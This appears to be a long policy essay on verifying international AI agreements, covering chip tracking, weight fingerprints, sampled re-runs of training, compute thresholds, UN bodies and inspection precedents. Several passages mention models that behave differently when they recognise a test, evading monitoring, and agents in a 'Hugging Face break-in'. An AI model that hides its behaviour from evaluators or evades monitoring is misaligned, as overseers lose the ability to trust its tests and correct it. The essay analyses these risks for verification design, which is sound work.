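### Following the chips

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates it as deployable now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines site visits with material records, remote cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Visits need a lot of staff, though, and show only what was there on the day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections as a less intrusive option, since they disrupt a site mainly while inspectors set up the equipment.

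Inspectors wouldn't need to see every chip. Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 20,000 of them to another site. The inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 150 are where they should be is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the state would probably have to explain a missing chip. It could try putting false serial numbers on other chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to fake.

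Sampling works only for chips on the list. To find unlisted chips, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch, whereas a state could hide a data centre underground or divide the work among many small ones. Inspectors would also have to trace chips already sold, which would be harder. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped between 1.5 and 2 million H100 chips in 2024.

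Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location without a government having to let anyone into the building. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracts the key, a different machine can answer in the chip's place, so this method needs better protection against tampering than chips have had so far.

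### What are the chips doing?

A chip that is where it should be might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The most direct way to find out is to have the chip record the jobs it runs. Some chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular model.

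The certificate can identify a model without containing it. A standard calculation called a hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the string or to construct another file that matches it. A state could hand over the fingerprints of its code and weights on the day it finishes training and keep the files secret. If it later offered a different model for testing, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Hashing is old and dependable, but it is much harder to make sure that the state fingerprinted the right files and left none out.

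Current chips can't be trusted to do that against a government. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break the security of an Intel module with a high security certification. In 2024 researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Some hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

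Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because the two states could design them together, keep them simple and take apart a random selection of them. One kind would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work. Another would measure how much power the chips draw, since a secret job on top of the declared one would use extra power. With both kinds, the states would have to infer the work from outside the chips, which could lead to errors, and a thorough system might need a device for every chip.

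Scher and Thiergart also describe a limit on communication between groups of chips that could prevent large training runs without anyone reading the code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge updates, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but restrict each group's connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to check that nobody added a cable.

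### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Suppose a state divides a training run into 10,000 stretches and hands over the fingerprint of the weights at the end of each one. The inspectors choose 60 stretches at random. For each, a neutral facility loads the weights from the start of the stretch, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the weights the state saved at the end. If 5% of the stretches were falsely declared, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, using 0.6% of the computing used in the original run.

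The comparison can't always be exact, because chips may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might exploit this tolerance, or design the data so that an invented history passes the test. Researchers have proposed countermeasures, but nobody has a complete set. Repeating samples also shows only that the declared work was real, so inspectors still have to add up the hours on every chip to see whether there was time for anything else.

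The neutral facility is itself a problem because the inspected state has to bring its most valuable secrets there. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard the computers while the inspected state controls the room around them. The state would search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much data can come out. The inspectors could trust the result because the computers are theirs, and the state could see that its model weights hadn't left. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

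### People who might talk

Someone involved in a violation might report it. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A treaty could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, allow anonymous reports and pay rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. These methods need no new technology, and they make technical cheating riskier, because a state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers, who might report it.

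Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose a small team for its loyalty and watched it closely. The number of people who have to know may also be falling, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Baker and colleagues expected automation to weaken these methods. National intelligence agencies would still be a source of evidence, as they have often told the IAEA about nuclear violations it had not found itself. States would presumably keep spying on each other's AI projects with or without a treaty.

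### A training run that is hard to hide

To see what inspectors would be looking for, suppose that a state wants to break the agreement with a training run of 10^26 operations, and that each of its chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. At $30,000 and 700 watts each, the chips would cost $3 billion and draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A state could hardly buy, house and power them without suppliers, builders and foreign intelligence agencies noticing.

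The state could use 10,000 chips instead and wait 289 days. It could also link 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, if its engineers could make training work efficiently over the distances between them. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The state might do better to hide the run in a data centre the inspectors already know about. If it has a million declared chips, the forbidden run needs less than 1% of the 365 million chip-days they provide each year. Running it on 100,000 chips for a month would use a tenth of the country's capacity, which power meters might well reveal. If the state used 10,000 chips for most of the year instead, the run could fall within ordinary measurement error. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on outside measurement work best when a small undeclared fraction does not matter much. As countries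 acquire more chips, the same fraction is enough to train a larger model.

### The same number buys more each year

Limiting computing is useful only if dangerous models need a lot of it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the imaginary treaty, Anthropic could have trained those models without taking any of the agreed tests.

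The cause is better methods, which let developers reach the same level of capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of improvement by putting the results of many tests on one scale. They modelled a system's capability C as

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Using families of Llama models whose members shared the same methods but differed in size, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

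If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now.

| Time from now | Operations for the same capability | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 10^26 | 2.9 million | 289 days |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 480,000 | 48 days |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80,000 | 8 days |

In two years, a thousand chips could do the job in 80 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger efforts, in which thousands of chips work for several months. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates for individual model families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, the same capability would take only 2 × 10^24 operations after one year.

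The disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, and that what matters is how much compute dangerous capabilities require. Nesov seems right, and some developers certainly use more compute. Our World in Data reported an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. But about half of the notable models in the same database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so negotiators would have to choose a threshold without knowing which existing models it covered.

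States could set the compute threshold lower. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June for rules on large developers. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, expects this to cover more Claude models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. At a sixfold improvement in training efficiency each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Each further cut would also cover more universities and small companies, and require inspectors to detect smaller training runs.

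Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed threshold to last. They think governments can use verification to monitor the most advanced models for long enough to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has them. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip manufacturing or the large experiments that lead to better methods. On this view, a threshold is useful for a few years at a time, and that may still be worthwhile if the next few years are the most dangerous.

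### Could a treaty limit something closer to capability?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It is attractive for verification because inspectors could calculate it from the weights in a neutral facility, using text the developer had never seen, without knowing how the model makes its predictions.

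However, later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards successful answers, which could create other safety problems.

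Loss can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Radar Digital reports that improvement on measures of capability didn't speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with evidence of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measures are closer to what governments worry about, but a rival state would find them much harder to check than a count of chips.

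### Models already in use

A limit on training also doesn't cover what people do with a model afterwards. A state could train a model legally, pass every test and then use it to attack another country's power grid. A smaller model can also make up for some of its weakness by working longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Existing thresholds don't count the computing used to run a model.

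Ansari examined 20 methods of governing models in use, such as identifying customers, filtering requests and confirming which model produced an answer. Fifteen build on technology that companies already sell or use. But Ansari rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed on five. The conclusion is plausible anyway, because most of the methods depend on an honest company to operate them, and a government that owns the data centre can switch off the filter and write the logs itself.

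*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about a treaty that would forbid states from using AI for certain kinds of AI research. Companies already scan requests for prohibited uses and could fairly easily add another, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered every request would be very hard. Verifying this would also mean monitoring what ordinary people ask, which Ansari considers a greater threat to privacy than monitoring a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights under strong security in a single, closely watched data centre. This might work for a few very powerful models, but it can't work for a model whose weights are already public.

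### A green light instead of a blueprint

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy. They could measure a sealed container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier keeps the design secret. It is a box of electronics that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. The criteria might be that the container holds plutonium, of weapons grade, and more than a certain amount of it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No treaty has yet relied on such equipment to confirm warheads.

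The neutral facility for AI would work in much the same way. A state would submit its model, and the inspectors' program would check the model's fingerprint, run the agreed tests and output a short result. As in the nuclear case, the inspected state worries that the facility will leak its secrets, and the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged the result.

Inspectors would learn less from the light when checking an AI model than when checking plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium has a known connection with bombs, and it gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Nobody has found an equally dependable sign of a dangerous model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The nuclear threshold is also more stable. For decades, the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb. If bomb designers improved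 as quickly as AI developers, that figure would fall to about 1.3 kilograms next year and 220 grams the year after.

### What the inspectors could sign

With enough access and several years of research, inspectors could probably certify quantities such as the number of chips at a site or the approximate size of a training run. They could also confirm that the model in use has the same weights as the one they tested, and that an agreed test ran properly on that model and produced a certain score. The model's opacity doesn't prevent any of this, because understanding every weight would not make a chip count or a fingerprint of the weights easier to check.

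Inspectors couldn't certify how a model would tend to behave in situations nobody has tested. Scher and Thiergart write that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve every security and identity problem, because the science of testing models is still young. A neutral facility could run more probing experiments, such as suppressing a model's test-recognition features, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inspectors could then be sure of the measurement, but rival governments might still disagree about what it meant.

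Secrecy makes that disagreement harder to settle. Inspectors would want to hide their test questions, and the other state would then fear that the questions were meant to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting out only a very small amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". But the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in learned the agents' motives by reading what the agents had written. From a pass-or-fail result, they would have learned only that something was wrong. A treaty can therefore forbid a state to release a model that fails an agreed test, but a clause requiring honest models would be close to worthless, since neither side could tell whether the other had broken it.

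## Would states let an international institution look inside?

Before inspectors can run an agreed test on a model, a government has to give them access to it. The European Commission can require access to models sold in the EU. No global body has that power, and whether one ever gets it depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments.

### What the existing bodies may do

The UN's scientific panel may study AI but not inspect it. Resolution 79/325, in which the General Assembly set the panel's terms in August 2025, gives it no right to a company's files. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and their yearly report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. For instance, they can warn governments that a kind of test is unreliable, but can't tell them to ban a model that fails it.

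The General Assembly also confined the panel to non-military uses, but the same general-purpose model can be used in a benefits office and in an air force. The panel may study how often the model misreads a benefits application, but not how often it mistakes a school for a barracks. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. The exclusion therefore leaves out the uses over which those two countries have most reason to distrust each other, though the General Assembly might not have created the panel without it.

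The United States opposed the panel anyway. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Its independence is also open to question, since the Secretary-General proposes the members and governments appoint them. Guterres again called the panel "fully independent" when he presented its first findings in July (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

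His word proves little, but the panel's preliminary report is some evidence for his claim, since its findings that governments are understaffed and that developers control test data are unflattering to both. The finding about test data also points to a bigger weakness than the appointments, because even forty people fully independent of governments would still depend on companies for most of the evidence about frontier models.

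The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, names the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO among the bodies that run the Dialogue. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres told the delegates that somebody was running an experiment on their societies "without a plan and without consent". The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, order a test or fine anyone. At the end, its co-chairs summarise what the participants said.

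The bodies that test frontier models are national. In 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes, including the British and American ones. For the network's first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which they could do without Meta's permission because the model's weights are public. They need the developer's permission to test a closed model. The British institute has no legal right to enter a company and works by agreement with developers.

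Testing by consent has worked better than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models before release and published results that embarrassed their makers. But a company can narrow the terms or withdraw, and it is most likely to want to when it has something to hide. Consent given to one government also doesn't extend to others. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed that their AI bodies would share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. Their agreement, published as Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal rights or obligations. Although Norway is a close ally of Britain, the statement doesn't promise that Norwegian experts can examine any model that British testers see.

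### What happened in Bridgetown

More than 250 delegates attended the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, according to the Chinese state news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and had kept military uses off the agenda. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters beforehand that the framework Guterres would propose was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure, Global Issues reported.

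Guterres listed six things that the framework should contain:

- safety measures that states share
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that can't put the rest into practice alone.

States could agree on most of this without anyone inspecting the inside of a model. The exception is independent evaluation and oversight, where Guterres's position is hard to reconcile with his envoy's. Evaluators need someone with legal power to get them access. If the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, that power has to come from national law. Kenya could then use the framework to decide what to demand from an American developer, but the framework would not legally oblige the developer to comply.

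Non-binding agreements sometimes become part of binding law. The EU took its legal definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, whose AI principles are not binding. A common vocabulary for tests and incidents, which Guterres also asked for, could spread in the same way and would help regulators compare companies' results.

The UN chief's one-year deadline for an AI risk management framework looks optimistic. He leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. Nothing agreed in Bridgetown binds any state. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP news report, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

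The summit's more immediate proposals concerned money. Its Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua reported that participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, and Guterres has proposed a global fund. Gill illustrated the need with World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team could do little with an incident warning from an international body.

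### Three institutions that AI governance might copy

People who propose something stronger usually start from an existing institution. The three most common examples differ greatly in what they would need to see.

| Existing model | What an AI version would need to see | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Chips, data centres and training records, and the models themselves if the rules concern their behaviour | Report a violation to its member states |
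| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A country's AI laws, its regulator's staff and a sample of the regulator's case files | Report weak national oversight, so that other countries can restrict trade |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Published research, and whatever companies volunteer | Establish what is known and how firmly |

The IAEA is the most intrusive precedent, and the people most worried about catastrophe favour it. But model weights differ technically from plutonium, and the political bargain behind the IAEA would also be hard to repeat. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections to show that they aren't building any, and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such general duty. An AI inspectorate that followed this pattern would inspect countries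 such as Barbados and Kenya but exempt the two with the frontier models, which are the ones it would need to start with to be worth having.

An international AI institution would also take time to build. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. States did not agree on a model for giving inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activity until 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Even now, the IAEA's board can do little about a serious violation except refer it to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

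Aviation oversight is less intrusive. ICAO sets standards and audits whether each country's aviation authority can enforce them, but it doesn't inspect airliners itself. It can't ground airlines, but the United States and the EU restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they consider too weak, which gives those countries' governments a strong reason to improve it.

Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that it did so properly. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and exports of AI chips to those jurisdictions. An American developer would give access to its weights only to American officials, whose work the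 international auditors would examine.

This is probably the easiest of the stronger governance models for a major power to accept, since no foreigner needs access to an AI system. It has three weaknesses that aviation oversight doesn't.

An aircraft has to land in the country whose rules it must satisfy, but a model in a data centre abroad can serve that country's customers or attack them. Refusing AI exports from an uncertified country would not stop an attack from abroad, and neither would Mottley's off switch.

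Aviation authorities also get regular feedback. Accidents and near misses are visible, investigators explain most of them, and if an authority certifies unsafe aircraft, some will eventually crash. A regulator that is careless about rare AI catastrophes could have an excellent record until the first one. Auditors might end up certifying countries because their paperwork is in order. To avoid this, they would have to repeat some of the regulator's tests on real models, which would require much of the access that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

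Sanctions would also affect states unequally. A ban on chip exports would hurt most countries badly, but the United States has little to fear from one because American companies design most of the advanced chips. The first jurisdictions to fail an audit would probably be poor ones with no AI regulator to examine. Unless they first received the support that Guterres wants, a scheme intended to restrain the leading developers could begin by cutting off chip exports to countries such as Barbados.

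An AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would make the fewest demands on anyone, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is already close to that model. Hundreds of scientists assess published work for the IPCC, which runs no experiments of its own. Government representatives then approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for their governments to disown the result.

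That method suits climate science because most of the evidence is public. Researchers anywhere can download the temperature records and rerun the analysis. The best evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that made it, and outsiders who see it may not be able to publish it, as METR found at Anthropic. The IPCC also takes five to eight years to complete each full assessment. The UN's panel reports every year and adds shorter briefs, which helps, but companies replace their models every few months, so a yearly report will describe the previous generation.

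### Who gains from opacity?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* challenges the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that governments would like to see inside AI systems if they could. It argues that opacity in modern AI is permanent because it comes from the complexity of the models. It also argues that opacity benefits companies, which keep their lead by disclosing little, and governments, which treat the details of frontier models as security secrets. The paper concludes that everyone with the power to block rules demanding full explanation will resist them. Oversight would therefore have to work through procedures such as audits, certificates and appeals, and influence would pass to whoever runs the procedures that others trust.

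According to the paper, this creates an opening for "technological swing states", middle powers that have real technical capacity and deal with both Washington and Beijing. It gives three examples. South Korea delays its commitments and hedges. Singapore cooperates with each side on particular tasks and offers certificates and audit methods that both can use. India tries to change the subject of negotiations, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit by moving the discussion from security towards development.

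The argument about companies is persuasive, but the evidence for it is mixed. The paper cites the five to twelve months by which open models trailed closed ones as a sign of what restricted access is worth. That gap could equally reflect the closed developers' money and chips. Companies' selective openness is a better example. Anthropic gave METR's staff desks in its offices but kept the right to redact their reports, as one would expect from a business that benefits both from being trusted and from being hard to copy.

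Much of the argument about the three countries rests on things other than the opacity of models. South Korea won temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. It could do this because the world needs its memory chips, and it would have had the same leverage if neural networks were easy to understand. India's success at the G20 concerned the goals of AI policy, which countries would disagree about however transparent the models were. These two cases show that states gain from keeping their own intentions vague.

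Singapore fits the theory best. If nobody can verify a model's internals, a certificate from a competent and fairly neutral government is worth more. But the paper doesn't give a case in which another government accepted Singapore's certificate instead of doing its own checks. It's also hard to say what would count against the theory. Singapore's prime minister was among the first signatories of a September 2026 appeal for an institution to verify AI rules, which might show that a swing state wants less opacity, or that it hopes to host the verifiers. The paper presents its cases as an initial exploration and doesn't claim a full causal theory.

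The paper's practical conclusion that oversight must rely on procedures is about half right. Procedures can work where explanation fails, and many of the duties now in force are procedural. But the paper treats procedures as a substitute for looking inside a model, when they can also be a way to do it. The paper warned that the EU's rules risked becoming largely symbolic because companies could plead trade secrecy. Since then, the Commission has adopted a procedure for requesting a model's weights. If a model behaves well only in tests, a procedure that doesn't examine the model itself would also miss what matters most.

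Another weakness of procedures is that a new government can revoke them. For American oversight, the paper relies on Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to assess the risks of frontier models. President Biden signed the order in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A simpler explanation may be more useful to anyone designing an institution, namely that states refuse inspections when they expect leaked secrets to harm them more than the inspections would protect them. Suppose two rival states each see a 30% chance that the other will secretly build a forbidden model, which would do them 100 units of harm. Inspections in both countries would cut that chance to 10%, reducing each state's expected harm by 20 units, but would also leak some technical secrets. If the leak harmed the leading state by 25 units and the trailing state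 by 5, the leader would refuse inspections and the other would accept. Both would accept a better-designed inspection that reduced the leader's loss to 10.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a state that refuses inspection today may accept it later, depending on what inspections reveal, how much each side fears the other, and who is ahead. They also suggest that a country risks little by supporting inspection when it has nothing to inspect.

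### What governments have said

The United States has been the bluntest in opposing regulation. Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", and also opposed anything else that would control and stifle what he calls super intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

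Reports differ on one word in that sentence. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, also has "robust". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, has the similar-sounding "globalist". If Trump objects to globalist regulation, he might still accept strict American rules, and foreign governments could then try to have those rules recognised abroad, much as Trager and colleagues propose, but if he objects to robust regulation, there would be no such rules to recognise. Two of the three reports support "robust", though both may come from the same transcript.

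In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

Yet the US government is willing to control other countries' AI. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to stop data centres in several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. A new Commerce Department rule would require operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences. The US government therefore already uses, for its own purposes, the main sanction that an international certification scheme would need, and it would have to be persuaded to let others use it.

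It has also been willing to talk to China directly. In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they went further in Shenzhen. That would be important if true, but one of the two governments needs to confirm it before anyone relies on it.

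China is much more welcoming in its public statements. According to China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, where Trump warned against regulation, Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, possibly based in Shanghai.

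None of these statements offers to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese model. Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the country's internet regulator and undergo security assessments, so the Chinese state has its own ways to look inside. "Human control" is compatible with each government controlling its own companies and showing nobody the results. But calling the offer empty would be unfair, because the other side hasn't tested it by proposing a specific inspection.

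The EU has come closest to asking for an inspectorate. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the appeal that Norway and Finland launched in September, along with leaders or ministers from 20 countries. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before release by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit, 32 states had signed. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

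Von der Leyen's signature fits with what the Commission already does, but Europe gives up little by it, since most of the models that inspectors would want to see are American or Chinese. A harder test would be whether the EU let a UN inspector examine a European developer on the same terms, or passed on what its own evaluators found.

Small states want both protection from AI and access to it, and these aims can conflict. Mia Mottley of Barbados complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them, and argued that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and regulate AI systems. She also wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Strict international rules would help with protection, but they might make AI scarcer or more expensive in the countries that have the least of it. This may be why the summit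 focused so much on chips and funding. Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic appeal, which calls for stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access.

### Inspections that states once refused

Governments have changed their minds about inspectors before. For decades the Soviet Union rejected most on-site inspection as a cover for spying. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, it let American inspectors keep a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could check what left the plants but had no general right to move around inside. The main change was that both governments now wanted the missiles gone.

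The closest precedent for inspecting AI companies may be the inspection of chemical plants rather than nuclear ones. Since 1997, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private factories that make substances with both ordinary and military uses. These factories' owners have trade secrets too, so the treaty allows "managed access", under which a plant can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, in part because it would have lost some exports if the United States had stayed out.

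That convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

Governments could use the lesson about exports soonest. If the EU and the other states behind the Nordic appeal made outside evaluation a condition of sale, as Macron suggested for the principles of his Paris Call, developers would have a commercial reason to accept managed access even if Washington signed nothing. But foreign buyers would have no leverage over a model still in internal testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in, because the condition applies only to what a company wants to sell.

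## What would have to be explained, to whom, for international oversight to work?

Governments that made outside evaluation a condition of sale would still have to decide what explanation to ask for. Nobody can give them a full account of a frontier model's computation, and most oversight doesn't need one. It is more useful to identify the least explanation each oversight task requires, because every extra demand makes the developer disclose more confidential information and gives officials more to review.

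### The least that each task needs

Table entries marked P come from a published proposal or an existing rule, and those marked I are inferred from the evidence on testing, auditing and verification. Every entry in the last column is a judgement.

| Task | Least explanation | Who receives it | How to test its accuracy | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the science | All test results, good and bad, with the model version and test conditions (I) | National testing bodies, which report to the UN panel (I) | Outside experts run their own tests on the same version (P) | Yes for models on sale; otherwise only if the developer agrees |
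| Set standards | What each test measures, and why a bad result predicts harm (I) | An international body of safety authorities (P) | Two laboratories test the same model and compare scores (I) | Reporting forms exist, but few agreed measures |
| Verify compliance | Declared chips, training runs and model fingerprints; a safety case if the rule concerns behaviour (P) | Inspectors for the declarations; the developer's own government for the safety case (P) | Chip counts, and repeating samples of the declared work (P) | Site visits, yes; most of the rest needs research |
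| Respond to incidents | What the agent did, when, through which accounts, and how to stop it (I) | The victim first, then incident teams and other users of the model (I) | The victim compares the company's logs with its own (I) | Yes, if somebody kept logs |
| Secure redress | What counted against the person, and who is responsible (P) | The person, and a court or regulator (P) | Rerun the case with one detail changed (I) | Often at home, rarely across borders |

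Assessment requires very little knowledge of how a model works internally. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues synthesises existing evidence. More than 100 experts helped with it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Such an assessment suffers if companies publish their good results and drop the bad ones. To prevent this in medicine, leading journals have refused since 2005 to publish drug trials that were not registered in advance. AI developers could likewise give a national testing body a list of the tests they plan to run. Anyone could then see that a result was missing, without knowing anything about neural networks.

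For a standard, someone has to explain the test. A regulator in Nairobi needs to know what a score of 3 out of 4 measures and why a low score is a concern. If one laboratory gives a model 3.6 and another gives the same model 2.1, the standard isn't ready. The G7's voluntary template, described in *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, shows that companies in several countries can report under the same headings, but their numbers may still not be comparable.

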